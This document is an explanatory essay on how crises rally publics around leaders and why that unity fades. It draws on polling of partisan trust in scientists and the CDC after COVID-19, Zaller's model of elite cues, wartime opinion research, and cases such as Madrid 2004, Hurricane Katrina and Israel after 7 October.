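Party differences over the pandemic were common outside the United States. *Public opinion concerning governments' response to the COVID-19 pandemic* uses Pew Research Center polls from June to August 2020. In every country surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to say that their country had handled the outbreak well. *Politicians Polarize and Experts Depolarize Public Support for COVID-19 Management Policies* compared several countries and concluded that the United States "was not exceptionally polarized" over pandemic policy. The United States was unusual in having almost no rally around its national leader. In other countries, such a rally hid the partisan gap for a while.

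The American data don't support a specific figure for how many weeks near-agreement lasted. Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020. The first round of the reminder experiment took place 17 days later and found no sign of Democrats rallying to him. Any cross-party rally behind the president was therefore either very brief or too weak for the experiment to detect. Members of both parties in Congress still voted for large relief laws that March, so they could agree on emergency spending without their voters agreeing about Trump.

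## Did the pandemic raise trust in scientists, and who lost it afterwards?

The pandemic raised Americans' trust in scientists only slightly, and most of the lasting decline afterwards was among Republicans. Trust in the main federal health agency fell much further, first among Republicans and then among Democrats after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025.

### Confidence in scientists

Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The table shows the share with a great deal or a fair amount, from Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* Each party includes the independents who lean towards it.

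| Survey | Everyone | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap | Change in gap since April 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 86% | 82% | 91% | 9 | – |
| April 2020 | 87% | 85% | 91% | 6 | – |
| November 2020 | 84% | 77% | 91% | 14 | +8 |
| December 2021 | 77% | 63% | 90% | 27 | +21 |
| September 2022 | 77% | 63% | 89% | 26 | +20 |
| October 2023 | 73% | 61% | 86% | 25 | +19 |
| October 2024 | 76% | 66% | 88% | 22 | +16 |
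| October 2025 | 77% | 65% | 90% | 25 | +19 |

Overall confidence in scientists rose by one point between January 2019 and April 2020, which could easily be chance. The share of people with a great deal of confidence rose more, from 35% to 39%, but only because it rose from 43% to 52% among Democrats. It stayed at 27% among Republicans.

Even that increase may have had little to do with the pandemic, because confidence in scientists was already rising. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that it rose from 76% in 2016 to 82% in late 2018 and 86% in January 2019. In October 2025 it was 77%, which is 10 points lower than at the start of the pandemic but no lower than in 2016.

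The partisan gap, however, is new. It grew from 6 points to 27 in twenty months and has hardly changed since, allowing for sampling error of several points. The gap also widened on another Pew question, whether science has had a mostly positive effect on society, from 5 points in 2016 and 7 in 2019 to 25 in 2025.

Some of the gap could come from people changing parties. If voters who distrusted scientists became Republicans, the gap would widen without anyone changing their mind about science. But party switching can't explain the 10-point fall in confidence across the whole public over the same twenty months.

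The share of Democrats with a great deal of confidence in scientists also fell, from 55% in November 2020 to 37% in October 2023, then rose to 44% by October 2025. Most of the Democrats whose confidence fell still had a fair amount, whereas many Republicans became distrustful. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence rose from 14% in April 2020 to 38% in October 2023 (Kennedy and Tyson, 2023, *Americans’ Trust in Scientists, Positive Views of Science Continue to Decline*).

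Confidence in all nine groups that Pew asked about fell between April 2020 and October 2023, including by 14 points for scientists, 9 for the police and the military, 13 for business leaders and about 17 for public school principals. *The surprising truth about trust in science* reports that the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in the scientific community also dropped sharply in 2022 in the General Social Survey, a long-running academic poll. It attributes this drop to a wider loss of trust in civic institutions. If the 9-point fall for the police and the military is a rough guide to that wider loss, only about 5 of the 14 points were specific to scientists.

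### Medical scientists and the CDC

Trust in medical scientists rose more than trust in scientists in general and fell just as quickly. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in medical scientists rose from 35% in January 2019 to 43% in April 2020, then fell to 29% by December 2021 and was still 29% in October 2025. Medical scientists are Pew's closest category to doctors, but the category covers researchers most patients never meet, so trust in people's own doctors may have changed differently.

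Trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency responsible for controlling infectious disease, fell much further. KFF, a health policy research organization, reports its polls on the agency in *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC*. At the onset of the pandemic, 85% of Americans, including 90% of Republicans, trusted the CDC to provide reliable information. By September 2023 only 40% of Republicans did, a drop of 50 points and about twice the fall in their confidence in scientists. The comparison is rough because KFF changed its wording over the years, as Hamel and Kearney (2026) point out in *Vaccine Attitudes and Trust*. The later questions asked about vaccine information, which had become an especially partisan subject.

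In Britain, trust also fell more for government scientists than for academic ones. In a 2025 survey reported in Times Higher Education's *Public losing trust in scientists, finds major UK poll*, 87% of people trusted university researchers to follow rules and regulations. Only 69% trusted researchers working for the government to do so, down from 78%.

### Political cues or the agencies' own conduct?

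There are two main explanations for the American decline. One, known as elite cues, is that Republican politicians and commentators attacked health officials, and their followers came to distrust those officials. The other is that officials lost trust by reversing their advice, making mistakes and supporting restrictions that harmed people.

The difference between the parties supports the first explanation. Republicans and Democrats heard the same federal advice and saw the same reversals, yet between April 2020 and December 2021 confidence in scientists fell by 22 points among Republicans and 1 point among Democrats. About a third of the Republican decline came by November 2020, while Trump was still president and before the public could get a vaccine, so arguments over vaccine mandates can't explain that part.

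*Politicians Polarize and Experts Depolarize Public Support for COVID-19 Management Policies* also supports the cue explanation, as its title indicates. But it concerns support for pandemic measures, and people can reject a measure because of the politician behind it without losing trust in scientists.

Still, the same advice was harder on some people than on others. Large shares of Republicans told Pew that the pandemic response gave too little priority to individual choice, the economy and the needs of schoolchildren. Many also thought health officials let their personal views influence policy and dismissed challenges too quickly. Someone who cares most about keeping schools and businesses open could lose trust in officials who supported closing them, even if no politician prompted them to. A poll can't show whether people formed these complaints on their own or heard them from politicians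 first.

Other evidence suggests that the officials' conduct also mattered outside the Republican Party. Pew Research Center's *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking* (2024) reports that 60% of Americans felt confused by shifting health guidance in 2022. In 2024, 45% called research scientists good communicators, down 9 points from 2019. Democrats' strong confidence also fell most while a Democratic president oversaw the health agencies, when cues from their own leaders should have supported it.

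Political cues and scientists' conduct probably both contributed, but to different parts of the decline. Confusing and changing advice could have made people in both parties less enthusiastic about scientists. It is much less likely to have opened a 27-point gap without politicians' influence, or at least without a difference in values that politicians made more prominent. The two causes can also reinforce each other, since critics can quote real mistakes. These polls were conducted once or a few times a year, so they can't show whether Republican trust fell just after particular errors or just after particular attacks.

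### Trust in science outside the United States

Trust in scientists rose more worldwide than in the United States during the pandemic, then fell below its earlier level. The latest round of the Wellcome Global Monitor, a survey funded by a London health charity, covered more than 140,000 people in 140 countries. According to Gale's *Trust in science falls as Covid-era confidence fades, finds global survey*, the share of people with a lot of trust in scientists rose from 34% in 2018 to 43% in 2020, then fell to 32% in 2025. Over the same years, the share with at least some trust in science rose from 77% to 80%, then fell to 72%.

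Few open sceptics seem to have changed their minds in 2020. Eurasia Review's *Trust In Science Falls Fastest Among Those Left Behind* reports that 13% of people had little or no trust in science in both 2018 and 2020, in the 108 countries surveyed every time. The three-point gain in trust therefore matches a fall from about 10% to 7% in the share who gave neither answer. By 2025, 19% had little or no trust.

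Trends varied widely around the global average. In Germany, 54% of people had a lot of trust in science in 2018, 67% during the pandemic and 60% in 2025, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Umfrage in über 100 Ländern*, so nearly half of the gain remained after five years. Western and Southern Europe were the only regions where trust was higher in 2025 than in 2018. Sub-Saharan Africa had no pandemic rally, and trust there fell in both later rounds.

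Strong trust in science also fell more among people who found it difficult to get by (16 points between 2020 and 2025) than among those living comfortably (10 points). American party politics can't explain that difference. John-Arne Røttingen, the head of Wellcome, suggests that struggling people may see science as one of several institutions that aren't working for them. He also thinks political disputes over vaccines and masks probably contributed to the global decline, though the survey doesn't establish its causes.

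Trust in scientists was fairly high after the pandemic. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues' survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries found average trust of 3.62 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), according to Lab Manager's *New Global Research Reveals Strong Public Trust in Science*. More respondents thought scientists were qualified (78%) than thought they were honest (57%) or cared about people's well-being (56%). A single survey can't show how much the pandemic raised or lowered trust.

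### Did trust in the CDC reverse in 2025?

In January 2025 a Republican president again took charge of the CDC. He appointed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, as health secretary. Trust then began to fall among Democrats and rise among Republicans, the reverse of the earlier pattern. A 2025 KFF poll found that, compared with 2023, trust in the CDC's vaccine information was 11 points higher among Republicans and 18 points lower among Democrats.

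Polls differ on whether Republicans now trust the CDC more than Democrats do. The table compares the results of KFF (2026) and the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Trust in CDC has fallen dramatically in the last year*.

| Poll and question | Date | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF: trust the CDC for vaccine information | September 2023 | 88% | – | 40% |
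| | January 2026 | 55% | 46% | 43% |
| Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health: trust the CDC's health recommendations | 2025 | 92% | 77% | 63% |
| | March–April 2026 | 34% | 47% | 67% |

In KFF's polls, Democrats' lead over Republicans in trust in the CDC shrank from 48 points to 12. In Harvard's, a 29-point Democratic lead became a 33-point Republican one within a year. The results may differ partly because KFF asked only about vaccines, and many Republicans who distrust the CDC on vaccines may accept its other advice. Democrats may also trust some of the information the CDC publishes while rejecting its new recommendations. In January 2026 the agency cut its routine childhood vaccination schedule from 17 diseases to 11. KFF interviewed people within weeks of that announcement and Harvard about two months later, when more Democrats may have heard of the change.

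These shifts help separate loyalty to a president from judgments of an agency. Republican trust in the CDC recovered about 11 of the 50 points it had lost, and by January 2026 most of that recovery had gone. If people simply trusted the CDC when their own party ran it, Republican trust should have returned to about 90%, its level during Trump's first term. Democrats had not always distrusted the agency under Trump either. In early 2020, 85% of all Americans and 90% of Republicans trusted it, which implies that roughly 80% of everyone else did too.

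The agency's actions in Trump's second term therefore seem to have mattered, as well as who was president. Among Democrats who had heard about the new vaccine schedule, 80% said it made them trust federal health agencies less. But much of the decline in Democrats' trust came before the new schedule, so they were also reacting to the new leadership or its earlier decisions.

Confidence in scientists showed little of this reversal. Between October 2024 and October 2025, it went from 88% to 90% among Democrats and from 66% to 65% among Republicans. Americans apparently distinguish between scientists and the agency that employs some of them.

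### Giving advice months after a shock

In April 2020, large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats had confidence in scientists. By the end of 2021, more than a third of Republicans did not, although Republican confidence has never fallen below 61% in Pew's surveys. Months after a shock, the greater danger for experts is that following their advice comes to look like taking a side, rather than that the public stops listening altogether.

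Who gives the advice matters more by then. An expert who speaks only through a government agency depends on that agency's reputation, which can change with its leadership. Drew Altman, the president of KFF, says in CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes* that the pandemic disputes left the country "without a trusted national voice on vaccines". University scientists and professional bodies can keep giving the same advice after an election, although they cannot put it into effect.

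People can also keep accepting particular advice after they stop trusting its source. In January 2026, at least eight in ten people in each party were confident that the measles and polio vaccines are safe for children. For the COVID-19 vaccine, 79% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were confident. The older vaccines had been used for decades before the dispute began. A measure that experts first propose during a crisis has no such record, so whether people accept it depends more on how much they trust the experts at the time.

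The share of Americans who wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates about scientific issues also fell, from 60% in 2019 and early 2020 to 48% in September 2022, and was 51% in October 2024. That month, two-thirds of Democrats wanted scientists to take part, while 64% of Republicans said they should establish the facts and stay out of the debate. Scientists who want a particular law may therefore get a better hearing from Republicans if they explain the danger and let politicians whom Republicans already trust argue for the law.

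## What brings post-shock unity to an end?

The best-supported cause is public disagreement among political leaders, which divides their followers too. The five main candidates, ranked by the evidence for them, are:

1. Leaders start to disagree. A large experiment and polls from several wars support this.
2. People return to their usual standards for judging the government. The evidence is one clean survey experiment and the timing of George W. Bush's decline in 2002.
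3. The policy fails or its costs mount. Support for wars does fall as deaths rise, but researchers dispute whether the deaths are the reason.
4. Attention moves on. This probably matters mostly because it brings the usual standards back, and there is little separate evidence for it.
5. An election nears. Elections have pushed opposition leaders towards the president as well as away from him.

Most tests of leaders' influence concern support for wars, so the ranking is less certain for approval ratings.

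### Zaller's model

In his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, the political scientist John Zaller explained how disagreement among leaders spreads to the public. *John Zaller's RAS Model* sets out the assumptions behind his three steps, which are receive, accept and sample:

1. Receive. The more closely people follow an issue, the more messages about it they hear and understand.
2. Accept. People resist messages that clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. In practice, they mostly accept what their own party's leaders tell them.
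3. Sample. Most people don't carry around a finished opinion. When a pollster asks, they answer from whatever thoughts come to mind, and recent thoughts come to mind most easily.

A hypothetical country has four groups of equal size: attentive and inattentive supporters of each of its two parties. Everyone starts with two thoughts in favour of the president and two against, so each person has a 50% chance of telling a pollster that they approve.

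In the first month of a hypothetical crisis, leaders of both parties make four statements backing the president. Attentive people hear all four and inattentive people hear one, but nobody has a partisan reason to reject any of them.

In the second month, the president's party makes another four supportive statements and the opposition makes four critical ones. Attentive people hear all eight but accept only those from their own side. Inattentive people hear one from each side and accept both, because they don't notice who is speaking. The table shows each group's thoughts for and against the president, and the resulting approval.

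| Group | Before the crisis | After a month of agreement | After a month of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, president's party | 2 for, 2 against (50%) | 6 for, 2 against (75%) | 10 for, 2 against (83%) |
| Attentive, opposition party | 2 for, 2 against (50%) | 6 for, 2 against (75%) | 6 for, 6 against (50%) |
| Inattentive, either party | 2 for, 2 against (50%) | 3 for, 2 against (60%) | 4 for, 3 against (57%) |
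| Everyone | 50% | 68% | 62% |

While leaders agree, attentive people in both parties shift their opinions in the same direction, and by more than inattentive people do. When leaders split, the partisan gap among attentive people grows from zero to 33 points, while inattentive people in the two parties still give similar answers. Overall approval falls by only 6 points, mostly because attentive opposition supporters have withdrawn their support.

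In reality, people don't fall neatly into attentive and inattentive groups. The chance that a message persuades someone is

$$P(\text{persuaded}) = P(\text{receives}) \times P(\text{accepts, having received})$$

and the two parts move in opposite directions when a message comes from the other party. Suppose opposition supporters who pay little attention have a 20% chance of hearing the president's case and a 90% chance of accepting it if they do. The president then persuades 18% of them. For moderately attentive people the figures might be 60% and 60%, which gives 36%, and for the most attentive 95% and 20%, which gives 19%. The people in the middle are the easiest to win over, because they hear the message but often don't recognize it as partisan.

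#### Does opinion follow these patterns?

Leaders agreed, for example, on Richard Nixon's wage and price controls of 1971. Nixon had previously opposed such controls, but when he announced them on television, commentators across the political spectrum praised the decision. Zaller (1992), in *The mainstream and polarization effects*, reports that support rose almost overnight from 37% to 82% among Republican activists, and by about 10 points among the whole public. Support among Democratic activists hardly changed because most had already favoured controls.

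Liberals split over Vietnam as agreement about the war broke down. In 1964 the Senate voted 88 to 2 to authorize force there. Over the next two years, according to *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012), moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war, while highly informed liberals turned against it as the first antiwar messages appeared. This split makes sense if the pro-war message was loud enough to reach moderately informed liberals and the antiwar message reached only the most attentive. It would be odd if liberals had simply been thinking the war over for themselves.

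The response to September 11 fits Zaller's model less well. Under that model, attentive people should have rallied most, since leaders of both parties supported Bush after the attacks. The Monkey Cage (2008), a political science blog, describes a study by Jonathan Ladd that used a panel survey from 2000 and 2002. People who knew little about politics rallied to Bush whatever they thought about defence policy. Those who knew more rallied less, and how much they rallied depended on whether they shared his views.

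There are two reasons they might not have. First, everyone heard about the attacks, so following politics closely made little difference to whether people got the message. Second, leading Democrats were criticizing Bush on domestic issues by 2002, so attentive Democrats may already have been leaving the rally when Ladd's respondents gave their second interview.

### Party leaders and support for wars

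Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at MIT, argues that the public follows its leaders on war. In *Assuming the costs of war* (2007), he used surveys from the Second World War and the Iraq War and found little evidence that people weigh a war's costs against its benefits. Their views depended on whether political leaders disagreed. According to Good Authority's *Public opinion dynamics during wartime*, which summarizes his 2009 book *In Time of War*, members of Congress from both parties united behind the war effort after Pearl Harbor, and the public kept supporting it despite terrible losses. Republican leaders strongly supported the Iraq War while Democratic leaders were divided, and the public split in much the same way.

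These two wars differ in other ways, most obviously in that Japan had attacked the United States and Iraq had not. Berinsky considers such differences. According to MIT Political Science, a New York Times Magazine article cites his book for the finding that major attacks affected support for wars, but that support mostly followed partisan conflict at home.

An experiment in Berinsky's 2009 book avoids comparing unlike wars. He asked 4,019 American adults about sending troops to defend South Korea, and varied what they read about the parties' positions, the reasons for intervening and the likely casualties. Support was 12 to 22 points higher when both parties backed intervention than when both opposed it. Changing the reasons and casualties moved support by 5 to 12 points. This is strong evidence that party positions affect opinion, but it probably overstates how much opinion shifts when a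 rally ends, because usually the president's party stays behind him and only opposition leaders turn critical, rather than both parties switching sides.

#### Why Iraq is an awkward case

Many Democratic voters opposed the Iraq War before it began, although few American politicians seemed to be telling them to. Researchers have offered at least four explanations:

- Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino, in work quoted by Good Authority, argue that some Democrats and independents took their cue from foreign leaders, whose opposition was widely reported.
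- Berinsky thinks Bush's own support for the war was enough. Democrats who distrusted him concluded that they should be against it.
- Gary Jacobson, as the Cato Institute describes his view, thinks Democrats formed their own beliefs about the reasons for the war.
- Zaller denies that Democratic leaders were united behind Bush. In the October 2002 vote to authorize force, 61% of House Democrats and 42% of Senate Democrats were opposed, and Al Gore, the party's last presidential nominee, had attacked the policy in a well-publicized speech.

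Party strongly shaped support for the Iraq war. In Jacobson's data, Republicans who doubted that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction or had helped the September 11 attackers still supported the war more than Democrats who believed both. Zaller's vote counts also make the Iraq case look less puzzling, since attentive Democrats must have known that their party was divided.

But if a critical speech, a foreign leader's objection and the president's own endorsement can all count as cues to oppose a war, it is hard to imagine a result that would contradict the theory. Zaller partly concedes this. He shows that his model can account for some well-informed Republicans also resisting Bush's policy, but he admits that it can fit so many patterns in a single survey that fitting this one explains little. Polls taken over time, like those on Vietnam, are a harder test.

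### Which criticisms reach people?

Leaders can influence only people who hear them, and most people hear them through journalists. Baum and Groeling (2008), in *Crossing the Water's Edge*, argue that news coverage of the debate between leaders may matter more than the debate itself. They coded every evaluation of the president and his administration that members of Congress made on the three main evening news programmes, for 60-day periods centred on the start of each major American use of force from 1979 to 2003. They then compared the coverage with polls.

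Research has found that news coverage often differed systematically from what politicians were saying. Groeling and Baum (2009), in *Journalists' Incentives and Media Coverage of Elite Foreign Policy Evaluations*, found that the evening news greatly over-represented criticism of the president by his own party and under-represented support for him. Conflict within a party is newsworthy because it is surprising. People who rely on television may therefore think that unity has broken down when only a few politicians have dissented.

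Baum and Groeling also found that the effect of a message depends on its credibility, which varies with the speaker, the listener and the message itself. Republican voters can easily dismiss a Democrat's attack on a Republican president because everyone expects it. They have more reason to listen when a Republican senator makes the same complaint, because he takes a risk by criticizing his own party's president. Criticism from the president's own party should therefore do the most to weaken a rally, and continued support from opposition leaders should be especially effective at prolonging it.

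Followers don't adopt everything a leader says. In Good Authority's *Why aren't Americans rallying around Biden during a war?* (2022), Peter Enns and Douglas Kriner describe a survey of 1,325 Americans taken a month after Russia invaded Ukraine. Donald Trump had called Vladimir Putin a "genius", but 83% of Republicans said Putin rarely or never acted in America's interest. Almost as many (79%) said the same of Joe Biden. Enns and Kriner conclude that criticism from Trump and his allies prevented a rally for Biden. But the survey has no data from before the invasion, so it can't show whether the criticism prevented a rally or Republicans would have rejected Biden anyway.

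### Returning to the usual standards

A rally can also fade without anyone changing their mind about the crisis. In Zaller's third step, people answer survey questions from whatever comes to mind. Soon after an attack, they are mostly thinking about the attack, but months later they may be thinking about their wages or health insurance.

Four months after the September 11 attacks, people still trusted the government on terrorism about as much as ever, while their trust on other issues was low, as it had been before the attacks. The best evidence for this is an ABC News question experiment from January 2002, in which 69% of people trusted the government on national security and terrorism and 38% on social issues. Hetherington and Nelson compare these results with earlier polls on trust in general. The 69% is higher than the 64% recorded just after the attacks, and the 38% is close to the 30%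 recorded in March 2001.

These figures give a rough idea of how quickly people's standards could have changed. Suppose that trust on each subject stayed at its January level throughout, and that a share $w$ of the public had terrorism in mind when answering the general question. Then

$$\text{general trust} = 69w + 38(1-w)$$

General trust in government was 64% in September 2001, 49% in December and 36% in July 2002. The equation gives a weight on terrorism, $w$, of 84% in September, 35% in December and about zero in July. A change in what people had in mind could therefore account for the whole decline, but a single poll can't show whether trust in government on terrorism was also falling by July.

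The timing of past declines in support also fits a return to ordinary politics better than a dispute over security. George W. Bush's approval among Democrats fell by about 20 points between the September 11 attacks and the spring of 2002, before the parties had any major quarrel about terrorism. His father's first rally in approval during the Gulf crisis collapsed during a budget fight in October 1990, while Iraq still occupied Kuwait.

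#### Attention

News organizations help decide which standards people use by choosing what to cover. Hetherington and Nelson therefore include the news moving on to other subjects among the reasons rallies end. This cause is hard to separate from the others because the news often moves on to the issues politicians disagree about.

Attention can also affect support for a particular measure. In a 1988 poll, Zaller notes, only 18% of Americans would have sent troops to defend Saudi Arabia from an attack by Iran. Within two years, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait and threatened Saudi Arabia, more than 75% favoured sending them. The second danger was different and much more real, but the example suggests that support for a measure may fall as a danger recedes and rise again if it returns.

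#### National and party identity

Unity might also end because people return to thinking of themselves as members of a party. Cindy Kam and Jennifer Ramos make this argument about Bush's approval after September 11 in *Joining and leaving the rally* (2008). In their account, national identity matters most when a rally begins, and party identity matters more as it ends.

The idea that unity ends when people return to their parties fits the Democrats, most of whom rallied to Bush in 2001 and had stopped supporting him by March 2003. It also explains why Republican support hardly fell. But approval among independents followed almost the same path as among Democrats. Many independents lean towards a party, so some of them may have been returning to one. The rest had no party to return to, so something else, such as the economy or the approaching war in Iraq, must have changed their minds.

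### Failure and rising costs

Support for American wars tends to fall as more Americans die in them. Althaus et al. (2014) report that researchers agree on this pattern but not on its cause. Some think casualties reduce support directly, some think they do so only under certain conditions, such as when the war is going badly, and others, including Berinsky, find no effect. Political disputes and other bad news also accumulate as a war goes on, so the correlation alone can't show whether the deaths cause the drop in support.

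Expectations of success may matter more than the number of deaths. In an exchange published in Mystery Pollster's *Iraq the Vote* (2005), Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argue that people's beliefs about whether the Iraq War would succeed predicted their continued support for it better than their beliefs about whether the original decision was right. The latter better predicted how they voted. But people who support a war may convince themselves that it will succeed, so part of the link between expectations and support could run the other way.

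Failure alone doesn't turn everyone against a policy. Zaller points out that most Republicans still supported the Iraq War in 2003 and 2004, after the Bush administration's main justification had proved wrong. Success doesn't guarantee that a rally will last, either. The elder Bush won the Gulf War but lost most of his gain in approval within months. Failure better explains the end of Jimmy Carter's rally, since his approval returned to its old level while Iran still held the hostages.

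Losses probably also matter more as time passes. In later research, Baum and Groeling argue that early in a war the president knows far more than the public and can shape how people see events. The president's account should carry less weight as people learn more from other sources. If that is right, leaders have the most influence during the first weeks of a crisis, and results matter more after a year.

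### Do elections end unity?

An election gives the opposition a reason to stop supporting the president. In early 2004, Bush's approval fell by 11 points as the Democratic primaries put his critics on the news. But the 2002 midterm gave many Democratic politicians a reason to keep supporting him. Zaller cites *Washington Post* reports that Democrats in Congress who privately opposed Bush's Iraq policy planned to vote for it because they feared a backlash from voters. A party strategist said that every House Democrat in a tough race would vote for it.

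These Democrats weren't following the polls. In September 2002, Gallup found that 79% of Americans would favour invading Iraq with United Nations support, but only 37% if the UN opposed it. The resolution Bush wanted did not depend on UN approval. Zaller thinks Democrats expected Republicans to call them weak and voters to agree once the campaign was under way. He calls this expected voter reaction "latent opinion", the political scientist V. O. Key's term for what voters will think at the next election, after both parties have made their case.

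An approaching election seems to make politicians pay more attention to what voters will eventually think. This will end unity if politicians expect the president's policy to become unpopular, and prolong it if they expect voters to punish dissent.

### Do leaders cause the decline or follow it?

If politicians watch voters this closely, some may break ranks because support is already slipping. Criticism and falling approval would then appear together even if the criticism persuaded nobody. Hetherington and Nelson raised a similar objection about how rallies start, arguing that opposition leaders fall silent because the public has already rallied.

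Zaller now accepts a version of this criticism of his own work. Politicians tend to take positions they think voters will accept, and stay quiet when they expect to be ignored. Researchers can only study the messages politicians send, which are the ones most likely to work, so they will overestimate how much influence politicians have. John F. Kennedy, for example, privately thought the United States had no chance of holding on in Vietnam, but that voters would reject him if he let it fall to the communists. He didn't argue for leaving, so nobody knows how many Democrats would have followed him if he had.

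The objection doesn't apply to Berinsky's South Korea experiment, because he chose at random which party positions people read about. Leaders can therefore move opinion. What remains unclear is how much of a real decline they cause, and researchers could learn more about this from the order of events. Let $S_t$ be the president's approval among opposition voters in week $t$, and $C_t$ the share of opposition leaders' statements that criticize him. A simple model is

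$$S_t = a\,S_{t-1} - b\,C_{t-1} + u_t$$
$$C_t = c\,C_{t-1} - d\,S_{t-1} + v_t$$

where $u_t$ and $v_t$ stand for everything else that changes. If criticism lowers approval in the following week, $b$ is positive. If leaders become more critical after approval falls, $d$ is positive. Both could be true, in which case a small dip in approval would encourage criticism that makes the dip larger.

Estimating how much opposition criticism contributes to the end of a rally would require weekly polls broken down by party and by how closely people follow politics. It would also require a dated record of everything opposition leaders said, including speeches that journalists ignored. Baum and Groeling's data cover congressional comments on the news, but only for about 30 days after each use of force. The September 11 rally took ten months to lose half its size, so a 30-day window would miss most of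 the decline.

Even weekly data could mislead, because a senator who expects approval to fall may speak out before the fall appears in any poll, and would then seem to have caused it. The most useful cases would be ones in which leaders broke ranks at a time they didn't choose, for example because of a scheduled vote or because someone leaked their private doubts. If approval then fell within days, mainly among attentive opposition supporters, the leaders probably caused the fall. If it had already been falling for weeks among attentive and inattentive people alike, the leaders were probably following the public.

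## Which shocks divide the public from the start?

A shock tends to divide the public when people blame their own government for it, or when the parties already disagree about the obvious remedy. Open division right after an attack is unusual, though, at least among politicians. In *Rallying Around the Flag?*, Chowanietz (2007) studied 181 terrorist acts since 1990 in France, Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Newspapers reported 141 of them, and in 119 of those (84%) the main opposition parties did not criticize the government during the next five days.

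Chowanietz set a low bar for unity, since he checked one newspaper per country and counted silence as support. Before 2001, opposition leaders in Congress did not openly back the president after any of the American attacks in his data, including the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. The 84% therefore measures politicians' restraint, and the public may have felt differently.

### When do opposition parties criticize the government?

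Spain was the main exception. From December 2000 to March 2004, the Socialists had a formal pact to support the conservative government against Basque terrorism. The opposition criticized the government less during the pact than in other years, based on subtracting Chowanietz's figures for those other years from his Spanish totals.

| Place | Reported attacks | No opposition criticism for five days | Share |
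|---|---|---|---|
| France | 32 | 25 | 78% |
| Germany | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Spain, outside the pact | 32 | 21 | 66% |
| Spain, during the pact | 26 | 25 | 96% |
| Northern Ireland | 25 | 23 | 92% |
| Rest of the United Kingdom | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| United States | 15 | 14 | 93% |

Opposition parties also criticized more often as attacks continued. Outside the pact, they refrained from criticism after all 36 attacks that were among a government's first three, 16 of the 19 that were fourth or fifth, and 42 of the 60 that came later. They refrained more often after deadlier attacks, but that difference could be due to chance.

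A rally was 17 percentage points less likely when separatists carried out the attack. This surprised Chowanietz, who expected parties to unite against people trying to break up the country. Separatist attacks may produce fewer rallies because parties often disagree about how to deal with separatists. Spain's main parties competed for votes over terrorism, while Britain's largely agreed on how to handle Northern Ireland and rarely criticized each other after attacks there.

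### Madrid and the wrong culprit

On 11 March 2004, three days before a general election, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. José María Aznar's conservative government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA, and kept doing so as evidence grew that Islamist extremists were responsible. An attack by ETA would have drawn attention to Aznar's tough policy on Basque terrorism, while an Islamist attack drew attention to the Iraq War, which he had supported against the wishes of most Spaniards. Protesters accused the government of hiding the truth, and the Socialists won the election on 14 March.

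In *Can Political Leaders Make a Difference?*, Sinkkonen (2016) compares Spain with Norway, where a far-right extremist killed 77 people in July 2011. Support for the prime minister, Jens Stoltenberg, and his party rose, and many people praised his calm statements. Sinkkonen asks how much credit or blame the two leaders deserve, although people commonly attribute the Spanish result to Aznar's errors of judgement. Unlike Aznar's government, Stoltenberg's didn't face a general election that week, and most of the victims were at a youth camp run by his own party, so it would have been hard to turn the attack against him.

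*The Effect of Terror on Institutional Trust* (Dinesen and Jæger, 2013) compared surveys taken immediately before and after the bombing. Spaniards' trust in political institutions, the media and the justice system rose significantly, though by different amounts and generally not for long. As with New Zealand's opposition voters in 2020, higher trust did not mean lasting support for the governing party. The election complicates the comparison, because people interviewed after it may have been thinking of the incoming government.

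### Solidarity without a rally for the leader

#### Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans at the end of August 2005, and television viewers watched people wait days for help. In a Pew Research Center survey on 6–7 September, 67% of Americans said George W. Bush could have done more to speed up relief (*Huge Racial Divide Over Katrina and Its Consequences*, 2005).

| Group | Bush could have done more | Federal response only fair or poor |
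|---|---|---|
| Black Americans | 85% | 77% |
| White Americans | 63% | 55% |
| Democrats | 85% | 76% |
| Independents | 71% | 64% |
| Republicans | 40% | 32% |

The racial gap remained when Pew took party into account, so Black Americans' support for the Democrats did not fully explain it. Two-thirds of Black Americans thought the government would have acted faster if most of the disaster's victims had been white, compared with 17% of white Americans.

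Yet the partisan gap in Bush's approval rating shrank from 70 points to 60 between July and September. His approval fell from 88% to 79% among Republicans but barely changed among Democrats, going from 18% to 19%, because he had little Democratic support left to lose. Petrol prices also rose sharply that summer, so Katrina may not account for all of the Republican decline.

Although people disagreed about whom to blame, they agreed on more than these figures suggest. Republicans and Democrats were about equally critical of state and local officials, and similar shares of each party and each race had donated to the relief effort. Most respondents (59%) said the events had made them more optimistic about human nature.

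Partisan blame isn't inevitable. In one experiment, researchers asked people to rank seven officials by how much they deserved blame for the deaths and damage in New Orleans. People who saw the officials' parties tended to blame the other party's officials, but they judged more fairly when they learned what each official was responsible for.

#### Israel after 7 October

The Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 killed about 1,200 people in Israel. If the patriotism account is right, a surprise attack by a foreign enemy should cause a rally. Israelis did unite behind the war effort and the victims. Reservists who had threatened to stop serving over Benjamin Netanyahu's plan to weaken the courts reported for duty, and groups that had organized demonstrations against him began organizing relief. Benny Gantz, an opposition leader, joined an emergency government within days.

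But Israelis did not rally to Netanyahu. In polls that month, more people preferred Gantz as prime minister, and Netanyahu's party, Likud, lost support. Many Israelis blamed him for failing to prevent the attack, but he was already unpopular with much of the country because of the dispute over the courts, so it is hard to tell how much each reason mattered.

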